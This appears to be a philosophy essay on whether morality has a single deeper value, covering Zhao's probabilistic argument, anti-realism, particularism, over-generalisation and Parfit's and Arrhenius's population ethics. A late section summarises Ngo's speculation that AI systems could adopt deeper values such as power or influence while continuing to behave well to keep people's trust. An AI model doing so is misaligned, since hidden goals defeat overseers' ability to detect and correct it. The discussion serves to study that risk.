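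The argument depends mostly on the assumption that all the plural patterns are equally likely. A pluralist can reject this assumption, because it implies that, before she consults her moral judgement, injuring people is as likely to be permissible as wrong. Suppose she instead gives each of the ten acts a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, because each harms somebody or lets somebody down. The chance that Nora judges any one of them wrong is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the chance that she judges all ten wrong is 0.82¹⁰, or about 0.137. That is about four times the 0.0349 in the top row of the table, so even a perfect fit favours separate duties.

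Zhao could answer that this pluralist is using the moral knowledge she is supposed to be explaining. But a monist who considers only ten features uses some too. Philosophers find candidates by searching for ones that fit, and they would have accepted many others if those had fitted better. With 1,000 candidates, a perfect fit favours separate duties by 2.8 to 1, and with about 357 it favours neither view. If the candidates may include combinations such as honkindness, every pattern of judgements has a candidate that fits it, and the advantage of unity disappears. Someone therefore has to limit the candidates without looking at the judgements, perhaps by counting only concepts that people already use for other purposes, as Ngo suggested.

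So a realist has some reason to accept a single value that fits nearly all her judgements, if someone finds one that wasn't designed to fit them. Zhao's argument gives her much less reason to expect that such a value exists before anyone has found it.

### If there are no moral facts

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths in the demanding sense. Some think every moral claim rests on a false presupposition. Others, called non-cognitivists, think moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval and don't describe anything. Zhao counts people who believe in moral truths as realists, even if they think those truths depend on human attitudes. Anti-realists, as he defines them, can't defend a simple theory by saying it is more likely to correspond to the moral facts.

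Quasi-realists are non-cognitivists who try to keep talk of moral truth. On their view, to say "it is true that lying is wrong" is just to say that lying is wrong. Zhao doubts that they can also assign probabilities to moral claims and do the same calculation. The strength of Nora's disapproval of a lie already expresses how wrong she thinks the lie is, and Michael Smith argued that this leaves nothing to express how sure she is. Nicholas Makins proposed that being sure might consist in having unmixed feelings. Zhao replies that the calculation also needs conditional probabilities, such as how likely promise-breaking is to be wrong if only suffering matters, and that nobody has explained why mixed feelings should obey the rules of probability.

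He allows that quasi-realists may still find a way. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that realists who reduce normative properties to other properties can copy many quasi-realist moves, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If he is right, it would be surprising if one side had an excellent reason to prefer simple theories and the other had none.

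Anti-realists could also value simplicity for reasons unrelated to truth, for example because a simple theory might be easier to use. Zhao objects that convenience is the wrong kind of reason, since nobody could justify killing one person to save five by pointing out how easy utilitarianism is to apply. He adds that appealing to convenience doesn't tell us how much of it would make up for the judgements a person would have to give up. He also doubts that simple theories are convenient. People make most everyday moral judgements quickly and easily, whereas a utilitarian may face a very difficult calculation, which is why Mill recommended relying on secondary principles.

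Quick judgement helps Nora least with the questions on which she most wants guidance. Suppose a test shows that she carries a gene for a disease and that her cousins may carry it too, and she must decide whether she has a duty to tell them. Brand-Ballard (2007), in *Why One Basic Principle?*, argues that a single principle has practical advantages mainly in questions like this, where someone must decide whether the basic duties support a further one. A pluralist has to work out what beneficence, not injuring others and respect for people's wishes each imply, and then how they combine, while a monist has only one principle to consult. This advantage is a reason to want a single principle, but it is not evidence that there is one.

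A moral argument for simplicity starts from what Shelly Kagan calls dangling distinctions, which people treat as morally important even though no more general distinction explains why. He imagines a slaveholder whose intuitions about when a gentleman must help someone being whipped fit a principle based on skin colour, but the fit doesn't justify the principle. Kagan concludes that people should reject dangling distinctions, including the one between doing harm and allowing it. Each rejection makes the theory simpler by leaving fewer basic principles. Zhao suggests that an anti-realist might support this argument by appealing to fairness. If Nora blames Tom for breaking a promise but excuses Jane for breaking one in the same circumstances, she treats Tom unfairly unless she can explain the difference.

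Zhao replies that many dangling distinctions don't trouble us, such as the one between friends and strangers. Most people also think that drowning someone is worse than letting him drown, and they are more confident of this than of any general ban on dangling distinctions. And explanations have to stop somewhere, since even a consequentialist has no deeper reason for distinguishing more good from less. These replies seem to me to defeat a general ban, even if the slaveholder's case remains troubling.

 

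People can reject the slaveholder's principle without any such ban, because skin colour makes no difference to how much a whipping hurts.

A last defence appeals to personal preference. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who was not a realist, said he wanted general principles because he wished to be "whole and interconnected". Zhao answers that moral judgements concern what other people should do, and that a taste they don't share is a poor basis for blaming them. He compares relying on such a taste to insisting on a film when everyone else in the group wants to go to the park. If a liking for simplicity led Nora to utilitarianism, it would not entitle her to condemn people who refuse to push the stranger off the footbridge. The objection has less force when she is judging only her own conduct.

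Zhao thinks anti-realists can still revise their values by removing inconsistencies that cause trouble and dropping distinctions they reject on reflection. He likens this to straightening the occasional intersection rather than demolishing whole neighbourhoods to make the streets fit a grid.

### Carlsmith's reasons to reflect anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had asked much the same question in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* (2023), though not in response to Zhao. Realists often treat intuitions as data and fit a curve to them. If there is nothing for the curve to describe, he asks, why not just do whatever seems right in each case?

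Part of Carlsmith's answer is that nobody can carry out an inconsistent plan, whether or not they care about consistency. Many people believe that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that there is no morally significant difference between the two. An anti-realist who holds all three beliefs may say that she doesn't much care about being consistent. Carlsmith replies that she still can't blame people who let nearby children drown, not blame people who buy suits, and treat the two groups alike.

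That seems right, and it gives anti-realists a stronger reason to be consistent than the practical convenience Zhao considers. But it doesn't give them a reason to prefer simple theories, because someone who judges every case separately can be consistent as long as she doesn't also claim to treat them all alike.

Carlsmith doesn't think a bare preference for order can fill the gap, because it looks weak beside the suffering and death often at stake. He isn't satisfied with money pumps either. To escape hers, Marta has to act against one of three preferences she really has, and she may care more about that preference than about $300.

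Carlsmith gives his own reasons in a sequel, where he describes a man eating pork who hears about a dog whose owner keeps it in a cramped crate and plans to eat it. The story horrifies the man. He knows that farmers keep pigs in similar conditions, but he feels nothing at the thought of the pigs. He wonders whether he is responding to soft fur, then finds that he would also pity a hippo. The best explanation is that he cares about whichever animals his culture treats as important. Once he sees this, he may not want to live by it, since in another culture it would have left him indifferent to the dog. Carlsmith thinks the man can decide to act on the pig's suffering even if he never feels much for pigs, and that this decision partly settles what he values.

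The principle in this example is fairly simple and fits the man's reactions well, but he may still reject it. Looking for it helped him because it showed him what he had been doing. An anti-realist therefore has a reason to look for principles behind her judgements, whether she finds one, several or none. Carlsmith sees an advantage in simple views, because a committed utilitarian knows what she is working towards, while someone who says that her values are "a big mess" may not. But he warns people not to distort themselves to be easier to describe, and admits that he can't say exactly how much self-examination is worth compared with other things. This is consistent with Zhao's main conclusion, because neither Carlsmith nor Zhao gives an anti-realist a reason to abandon many judgements for simplicity alone.

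### Those who expect no common source

Ross warned against "a hastily reached simplicity" that ignores the moral facts. A monist can agree that haste is a mistake and point out that Sidgwick took ten chapters to examine the rules of common sense. She can also argue that several duties can each be self-evident without being independent. It is obvious that 7 + 5 = 12 and that 6 + 3 = 9, yet both follow from the same few axioms of arithmetic. Ross's duties could likewise have a common source, but the monist still has to identify it.

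Critics of Ross's kind of pluralism often complain that it is a rag-bag of principles with nothing to unify them, and that it can't settle disputes when intuitions conflict. In *Rag-bags, Disputes and Moral Pluralism* (1999), Berys Gaut defends it against both complaints, particularly Brad Hooker's versions of them. The first complaint has little force on its own, because we should expect a rag-bag if pluralism is true.

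Isaiah Berlin thought that liberty, equality and other ultimate ends can collide, and that people who choose between them sometimes lose something that nothing else makes up for. He also blamed the belief in a final harmony of all values for much political cruelty, because its believers may think no sacrifice is too great to reach it. A monist can reply that loss without compensation doesn't require more than one value, since a doctor who can save only one of two patients can't make it up to the other. Heathwood cites Franz Brentano's remark that it would be foolish to say how many times more pleasure one gets from a Beethoven symphony than from a good cigar. If Brentano was right, even someone who values only pleasure may face options she can't compare. A monist who cares about suffering also has a strong reason to oppose inflicting it now for the sake of a distant and doubtful harmony.

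Particularists go further than Ross and Berlin, and deny that morality depends on principles at all. *A Matter of Principle* (Schroeder 2007) treats Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* and Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's *Principled Ethics* as the two books that brought the debate to a head. Dancy relied on holism about reasons, the view that the same consideration can count for an act in one case and against it in another. But a monist should expect this of everyday reasons too. If only suffering matters, the fact that a remark is true will count in its favour when it helps someone and against it when it merely wounds. To refute the monist, a particularist needs a case in which the deepest value itself counts the opposite way from usual. A torturer's enjoyment is a popular candidate, since it seems to make the torture worse. A hedonist has to say that the enjoyment is good in itself but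 far outweighed by the victim's agony, which many people find hard to believe.

Ross's followers disagree with particularists because they think people need general principles. Brand-Ballard argues that this puts them in an awkward position, since the advantages they claim for principles over case-by-case judgement resemble those a monist claims for one principle over several. Ross's followers can answer that it is possible to have too few principles as well as too many.

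Other philosophers object to moral theory itself. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams asked why anyone should expect the truth about ethics, if there is such a thing, to be simple. He thought that modern people have too few ethical ideas, whereas theorists tend to assume that people have too many and that some may be prejudices. He wanted to preserve concepts such as treachery and courage, which describe an act and judge it at once. A monist can reply that some concepts of this kind should be discarded. In the eighteenth century, English law punished sex between men with death, and many people had a rich vocabulary for condemning it. Jeremy Bentham argued from the principle of utility that the law should not punish it at all. This case is a good reason to have a way of criticising inherited concepts, though people could also have criticised the ones used here by asking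 whom the men were harming.

Annette Baier, writing in the same year, complained that courses in applied ethics teach several rival theories and show how their verdicts differ, which she thought makes students lose faith in all of them. She preferred to examine people's actual practices of raising children, keeping promises and trusting one another. A monist can reply that disagreement among theorists shows only that most of them are wrong, and that practices conflict as well. For example, a doctor who promises confidentiality may learn that her patient is a danger to someone else. Baier may still be right about the effect on students even if one of the theories is true.

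Hooker's answer to Williams's question is unusual in that he accepts there was no reason to expect one principle behind our moral beliefs. According to Alan Thomas, whom Brand-Ballard quotes, Hooker agrees that such a principle would be "a surprising contingency" and claims to have found it. His principle is roughly that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it. Because he wants the principle to match our considered judgements, he is aiming for a theory with no misfits, the case in which Zhao's argument is strongest. But he also gives some priority to the worst off and takes into account the burden of teaching people the code, and each can be weighted in many ways. If he would have accepted any of several hundred versions that happened to fit, then, on the figures for ten kinds of act, even a perfect fit would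 be no evidence that morality has a single source.

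## When a deeper value generalises too far

Hooker's principle could match every moral judgement people have made and still be wrong about cases unlike any they have considered. Anyone who adopts a deeper value takes this risk, because she wants it to settle new cases. She over-generalises if she uses it to settle cases outside the range where it had any support.

### Two rules that agree on familiar cases

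Suppose Nora gives money to aid projects and wants a rule for measuring how much good each one does. Let x be the number of people a project helps, in thousands. Under one rule, the project's value is x. Under another, it is x/(1 + 0.05x), so each additional person adds slightly less than the one before.

| x | First rule | Second rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.198 | 0.002 |
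| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.488 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.952 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.7 | 83.3 |

She has only judged projects that helped at most a thousand people. In that range the two rules differ by less than 0.05, and nobody's moral judgements are precise enough to tell them apart. So her judgements fit both rules, and judging a hundred more projects of the same size wouldn't help her choose between them.

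The choice of rule matters once the projects get bigger. If she is offered a 50 per cent chance of helping 1,000 people or the certainty of helping 300, she should take the chance under either rule. If both groups are a hundred times larger, she should still take the chance under the first rule, where it scores 50 to the certainty's 30, but under the second she should choose the certainty, which scores 12 to the chance's 8.3.

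Someone who values simplicity will choose the first rule, but the simpler of two formulas can be the false one. When a passenger walks forward along a moving train, adding her walking speed to the train's speed gives her speed past the platform, with an error far too small to notice. If both speeds were half the speed of light, adding them would give the speed of light, but the correct answer is four-fifths of it. Physicists found this out because they could measure very fast things, but Nora has no instrument for measuring the value of helping 100,000 people. She has only her judgement, which she has practised least on cases of that size.

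### Where the tails come apart

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, connected this problem with a fact from statistics. Even when two measures correlate strongly, the person who scores highest on one rarely scores highest on the other. Suppose grip strength and arm strength have a correlation of 0.9 in a group of 1,000 people. The strongest grip will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above average. That person's expected arm strength is 0.9 × 3.2, or about 2.9, standard deviations above average. The strongest arms in the group will be about 3.2 above, so they probably belong to someone else.

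Alexander thinks "happiness" works in a similar way. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, and children learn the word from such cases. But Scandinavians rate their lives highest on a scale from 0 to 10, Latin Americans report the most positive emotion, and people in African countries find the most meaning in their lives. Which group is happiest depends on which of these measures we choose to count as happiness, and nobody had to make that choice while learning the word.

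Alexander makes the same claim about morality. A utilitarian and a religious believer agree that we should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor. If both had unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might have everyone sing hymns for ever. Alexander admits that the comparison with strength breaks down here. The man with the strongest grip still has strong arms, but the believer would regard the rats as an abomination. He prefers to compare moral theories to railway lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then run to opposite ends of the map.

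He sees this as a difficulty only for people who, like him, think ethics depends on our own conception of morality, since others can do whatever is actually right. But they still have to find out what that is, and if they start from the same familiar cases, they face the same choice about how to generalise from them.

### The mere addition argument

Philosophers have studied this divergence most closely in population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Most everyday choices, such as which patient gets a medicine, don't affect how many people there will be. In those cases, total welfare is average welfare multiplied by a fixed number, so raising one always raises the other. We therefore can't use such cases to decide whether to care about the total or the average.

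Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) how much depends on the answer. In the table below, a life with welfare above zero is worth living, and a life at 80 is very good. The last two columns give two further scores for each population. One subtracts 10 from each person's welfare before adding the results. The other multiplies average welfare by n/(1 + 0.05n), where n is the number of people, so extra lives count for less, as in Nora's second rule.

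| | People and welfare | Total | Average | Total above 10 | Diminishing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 80 | 8,000 | 80 | 7,000 | 1,333 |
| A+ | The same 100 at 82, and 100 more at 20 | 10,200 | 51 | 8,200 | 927 |
| B | 200 at 52 | 10,400 | 52 | 8,400 | 945 |
| Z | 10,000 at 2 | 20,000 | 2 | −80,000 | 40 |

A+ looks better than A, because the original people are all better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. B looks better than A+, because the same number of people have more welfare in total and share it more equally. So B must be better than A, if "better than" is transitive.

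In Parfit's original version, the newcomers do not benefit the first hundred, hence the name "mere addition". *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) calls the version with a benefit "benign addition". This version is harder to resist, because even someone who ignores the interests of people who might never exist has to admit that A+ is better for the people who exist either way.

The same reasoning leads from A to Z. If we raise the hundred people to 82 again but this time add 9,900 people at 1, the average is 1.81. Giving all 10,000 people a welfare of 2 then raises both the average and the total and makes everyone equal. If each step is an improvement, 10,000 lives barely worth living are better than 100 excellent ones. Parfit's repugnant conclusion is the general claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better,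 even though its members' lives were barely worth living.

Parfit rejected the repugnant conclusion, as most philosophers do, and looked for a theory that avoided it. The last three columns each rank A above Z, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) describes problems with such theories. If only the average matters, a million people in torment are better than one person whose torment is very slightly worse. If we subtract 10 from each person's welfare, adding 100 people at 5 lowers the score by 500, while adding one miserable person at −20 lowers it by only 30. In the last column, adding one person at −10 to population A gives a score of 1,321, while adding 1,000 people at 1 gives only 161. These last two theories therefore sometimes rank creating a life of suffering above creating lives worth living, which is known as the sadistic conclusion.

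Parfit later suggested that no quantity of the lesser goods makes up for losing the best ones. He imagined each step towards Z removing something, first Mozart, then Haydn, then Venice, until people have only "muzak and potatoes". Critics reply by arranging days in a long series from the best to the dullest, each worse than the one before by no more than a pinprick. If some number of the best days is better than any number of the dullest, then at some point in the series, some number of days must be better than any number of the very slightly worse days that come next.

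### Arrhenius's theorem

No theory can avoid every cost of this kind, if the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, is right. He proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all of the following conditions, other things being equal:

1. If two populations are the same size, and the people in the first are equally well off and all better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
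2. If enough people rise from lives barely worth living to excellent ones, the result is at least as good even if one other person becomes slightly worse off.
3. If one person is slightly above some level of welfare and enough others are below it, putting everyone at that level is at least as good.
4. Some number of bad lives is such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them.
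5. Whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Anyone who cares only about total welfare violates the fifth condition. A hundred people at welfare level 80 have a total of 8,000. A thousand people at −50 together with 60,000 people at 1 have a total of 10,000, so the second population counts as better. With enough lives at 1, it would count as better however terrible and numerous the bad lives were. Arrhenius calls this the very repugnant conclusion and notes that someone could accept the repugnant conclusion and still reject this one, for example by giving suffering extra weight.

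The last part of his proof arranges five populations in a circle.

| | Population | Why it ranks at least as high as the next |
|---|---|---|
| P | Excellent lives and some bad ones | Condition 2, applied repeatedly |
| Q | Fewer excellent lives, and some barely worth living | Conditions 5 and 2 |
| R | Many people at one level, barely worth living | Condition 1, which makes R strictly better than S |
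| S | As many people as in R, all slightly worse off | Condition 3, applied repeatedly |
| T | The excellent lives from P and a great many barely worth living | Condition 4, with P as the next |

The circle implies that P is better than itself. Marta's ranking of jobs has the same fault, but hers came from a crude way of counting, while each step here comes from a principle that most people find hard to deny.

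The theorem belongs to a series. Arrhenius had argued in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000) that any ranking based on welfare alone that meets three reasonable conditions leads to at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius’s Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas gives much shorter proofs of the theorems in the series and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth.

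Leaving some populations unranked doesn't help, because the proof doesn't assume that every pair is comparable and the conditions require certain comparisons. Denying that "better than" is transitive doesn't help much, because Arrhenius says he can restate the result in terms of what people ought to choose, and then every available option is forbidden. A more promising reply is to deny that a finite number of slight differences connects an excellent life with one barely worth living. This lets someone rank excellent lives above any number of poor ones and still meet the conditions, but she has to explain where the gap falls.

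Arrhenius concludes that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. This affects pluralists as much as monists, since someone who accepted the five conditions separately, without deriving them from anything, would face the same contradiction. It also means that a single conflict with our considered beliefs in a remote case can't refute a deeper value, because every rival that meets the assumptions of the proof conflicts with those beliefs somewhere too.

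### Those who accept the conclusion

Huemer thinks the repugnant conclusion is true. He proposes five questions for deciding whether to revise an intuition. Does it conflict with other firm and widely shared intuitions? Could a bias explain it? Do several independent arguments count against it? Does it lack support from other intuitions and from any satisfactory theory? Does the opposite view have a natural explanation? Each yes favours revision, though none is decisive. Huemer answers yes to all five for the intuition that Z is worse than A.

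He suspects two biases in particular. People may imagine living in each world and prefer A, although the question isn't which world they would like to live in. They also can't picture very large numbers, so a billion lives feel much the same as a million. His argument from A to Z depends less on picturing numbers, because one can see that a change is better for everybody without counting the people.

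The second step is more doubtful than Huemer allows. It lowers a hundred people from 82 to 2 so that 9,900 others can rise from 1 to 2. We approve of equality mostly in cases where the rich lose a little and the poor gain a lot. Here a hundred excellent lives are ruined to make many others barely better, so the principle behind this step may itself be an over-generalisation. Huemer could reply by splitting the fall, as Parfit did, into many small ones that each look like an ordinary case of sharing.

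In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues (2021) took the more moderate position that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. Some of them believe the conclusion, some are unsure, and some think it makes no sense. Their agreement counts against treating repugnance as a reason to reject a theory immediately, though it isn't a new argument for the conclusion.

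Knutsson disagrees that no satisfactory theory exists. He thinks whether a theory seems satisfactory depends on intuitions that people don't share, such as whether one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering. Someone who thinks it can't will drop the second condition wherever the person who loses is already suffering, and won't see this as a drawback.

### How a first principle can erase the evidence against it

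People who adopt a deeper value may not notice that it generalises too far, because adopting it can change the judgements they would use to check it.

A contributor to LessWrong suggested that when most of our intuitions about something fit a pattern, we treat the few that don't as mistakes and replace them with whatever the pattern implies. This works well in geometry, where our guesses about which of two shapes is bigger mostly agree with their areas, and we are right to correct the ones that don't. The contributor thought people do the same with moral intuitions, where the method may be less reliable.

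Suppose Nora has ten judgements and adopts the first principle she meets that fits at least eight of them. Principle A contradicts judgements 1 and 2, and principle B contradicts 9 and 10. If she meets A first, she adopts it and reverses judgements 1 and 2. B now contradicts four of her judgements, so she rejects it. If she had met B first, she would have rejected A for the same reason. Two people who began with identical judgements could therefore end up with opposed principles because they met them in a different order.

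Nora's new principle fits all ten of her judgements. On the earlier figures for ten kinds of act, a perfect fit favours a single source by 36 to 1, but those odds don't apply here because she produced the fit herself.

A rule that works in geometry may fail in ethics because correcting moral intuitions can lead people to different conclusions. People who correct their guesses about area come to agree, and can check the result by cutting up the shapes, but doing the same with moral intuitions has turned some people into utilitarians and others into egoists. Another reader doubted that people correct their intuitions much, and thought they endorse simple theories in argument but go on acting from their old, complicated motives. This is probably true of many people, and it limits the harm, but only until they write their theory into a law or a machine.

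### When a value becomes a means

Values that don't fit the deeper one can also survive in a weaker form. In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake and later becomes a utilitarian. She concludes that honesty is valuable only for its effects, and starts lying whenever lying is useful.

When someone replaces a value with a deeper one, their behaviour may not change for years. Suppose Nora used to count a certain lie as a loss of 4, whatever its consequences, and telling it would gain 1.5. She then comes to care only about people's welfare. Discovery would do harm worth 20 and has a 20 per cent chance of happening, so the expected harm is 4. She still refuses to lie, apparently for the same reason. If she becomes a better liar and the chance falls to 5 per cent, the expected harm is only 1, which is less than the gain, so she tells the lie. The honesty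 her friends relied on now depends on how easily they can catch her.

Deriving a value from a deeper one doesn't always demote it in this way. If Nora derives honesty from respect for what people would want to know, telling Paul the truth about his novel is a way of respecting him and not just a means to a later benefit, so a lie he never discovers would still wrong him. To tell which kind of derivation she has made, she can ask whether she would still have a reason not to lie if nobody could ever find out and the lie had no other effects.

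### Ngo's predictions for AI

Ngo predicted in 2023 that advanced AI systems might go through the same process. He expects such a system to begin with values connected to whatever earned it reward, the score used to shape its behaviour during training. Its users would approve of some of these values, such as obedience and honesty. Others, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools, would be acceptable only in certain settings. The rest would be values that people dislike but sometimes reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy when it isn't. He thinks the system would behave mostly acceptably at this stage, because extreme misconduct would conflict with many of its values.

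The danger comes if the system then adopts a deeper value that covers these and leaves the good ones with less influence. Some of Ngo's examples are:

| Values from training | Possible deeper value |
|---|---|
| Emotional connection with people, appearing trustworthy | Influence over people |
| Curiosity, access to tools, stockpiling resources | Power over the world |
| Obedience, appearing trustworthy | High reward |
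| Human morality, coordination with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in ideal conditions |

Ngo says that two of his examples are helpful, presumably the last two. He worries because it is hard to predict which value a system would adopt, or to detect the change afterwards. A system that had come to value power might go on behaving well to keep people's trust. The change might also happen only when the system meets an unfamiliar situation. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well and thinks seriously about what he wants only after winning.

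Ngo also gives reasons for doubt. He expects AI systems to simplify their values less than people do, because artificial neural networks are less limited in size and data than brains. He also thinks that if a system rarely acts on its broader goal, training may push it back towards ordinary human values, since having the values it acts on would be simpler. Ruthenis objects that people generalise their values by doing moral philosophy, which is nothing like the process that trains a network, so the human examples don't support an explanation based on training.

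Ngo calls the idea very speculative. The closest he could come to an example was grokking, in which a neural network that seems to have stopped improving suddenly becomes much better at new problems after further training. Grokking involves tasks with known answers and shows nothing about values. Finding that an AI system's preferences were consistent wouldn't confirm the prediction either, since a system that gave several values fixed weights would also be consistent. To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to establish which values a system had at one stage, train it further, and then offer it choices outside the range of its training. Testing for demotion would also require cases in which the system had good reason to believe that nobody would discover a lie.

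### Concern for more people and animals

Some of the changes people are proudest of came from generalising a value. Ngo suggests that extending concern from our own welfare to other people's is, in a sense, the foundation of morality. In the eighteenth century, many British people thought it wrong to enslave a neighbour but acceptable to enslave an African. Abolitionists extended the first judgement to Africans. Around the same time, Bentham argued that what matters about an animal is whether it can suffer, not whether it can reason.

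Anyone who treated the old judgements as fixed would have opposed both changes. So a conflict with confident, widely shared judgements isn't enough to show that a principle generalises too far.

Abolition differs from the repugnant conclusion in two ways, however. First, slavery harmed Africans in the ways it would have harmed anyone else, so the principle applied to them for the same reasons that had supported it at home. The step from A to A+, by contrast, changes the number of people, which the familiar cases had held fixed. Second, slave owners and merchants had a financial interest in denying that the principle applied to Africans, and the enslaved people, who had no such interest, could say that this denial was wrong. If a bias makes us recoil from Z, nearly everyone shares it, so there is no obvious unbiased group to ask.

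### Tests for over-generalisation

Nora can write down her verdicts on twenty cases, look for a principle that fits ten of them, and then test it on the other ten. Suppose she searches through 1,000 principles that have nothing to do with right and wrong, each with a 50% chance of matching any given verdict. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the first ten verdicts, so about one of the thousand will do so by luck. That one has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of also matching the other ten. Like Daniels's independence constraint, this test guards against accidental fits. But it works only if she records her verdicts before she sees the principle. Otherwise, she may adjust them to fit it without noticing.

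Holding back only familiar cases does nothing about over-reach, since both rules for aid projects would pass. Holding back somewhat unfamiliar cases would help more. For a project that helps ten thousand people, the two rules already give 10 and 6.7, and Nora may have a fairly firm view about whether it does ten times as much good as a project that helps a thousand. She is less likely to have a reliable view about a project that helps ten million.

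She can estimate roughly where the familiar range ends by comparing rival generalisations. The second rule gives a value within 10 per cent of the first for projects that help up to about 2,200 people. If she can tolerate that error, she needs to know which rule is correct only for larger projects. In the table of populations, all four ways of scoring rank B above A+, which has the same number of people, but they disagree about A and A+, which differ in size. This suggests that the argument leaves the familiar range at its first step, from A to A+, although that step looks harmless.

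Comparing rival theories can mislead Nora, because they may agree only because they share a mistake, as most moral codes once did about slavery. The result also depends on which theories she includes, and she gets no guidance where they disagree. Someone with little power can often avoid those disagreements by sticking to acts that most moral theories approve of. Governments can't always do so, because policies on climate, health and family benefits affect how many people will exist, whether or not anyone has settled how those people should count morally.

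Nora can also keep her original values as a check on the new one, as Ruthenis expected an agent to do with any value it used as a shortcut. If the want-to-know value led her to a verdict that conflicted with both honesty and kindness, she would stop and look for the reason. For this check to work, she would have to go on caring about both values, and she could use a written record of her earlier verdicts to see whether either value had drifted.

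The check shouldn't be a veto, because an abolitionist's older judgements would have set it off too. Huemer's questions could help her decide what to do next, but the last two need care. They count against a judgement if no theory supports it and some theory explains the opposite view. That comes close to discounting a judgement because it doesn't fit the theory, which is the habit that hides over-generalisation. The questions about bias and independent arguments are more useful, because she can answer them without assuming that the simpler theory is true.

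Ngo suggests that AI developers might build a similar caution into their systems, since a network whose central parts often changed a lot would be less reliable. One method he mentions is lowering the learning rate, which limits how much each training step alters the network. That would slow harmful changes and improvements to a system's values equally.
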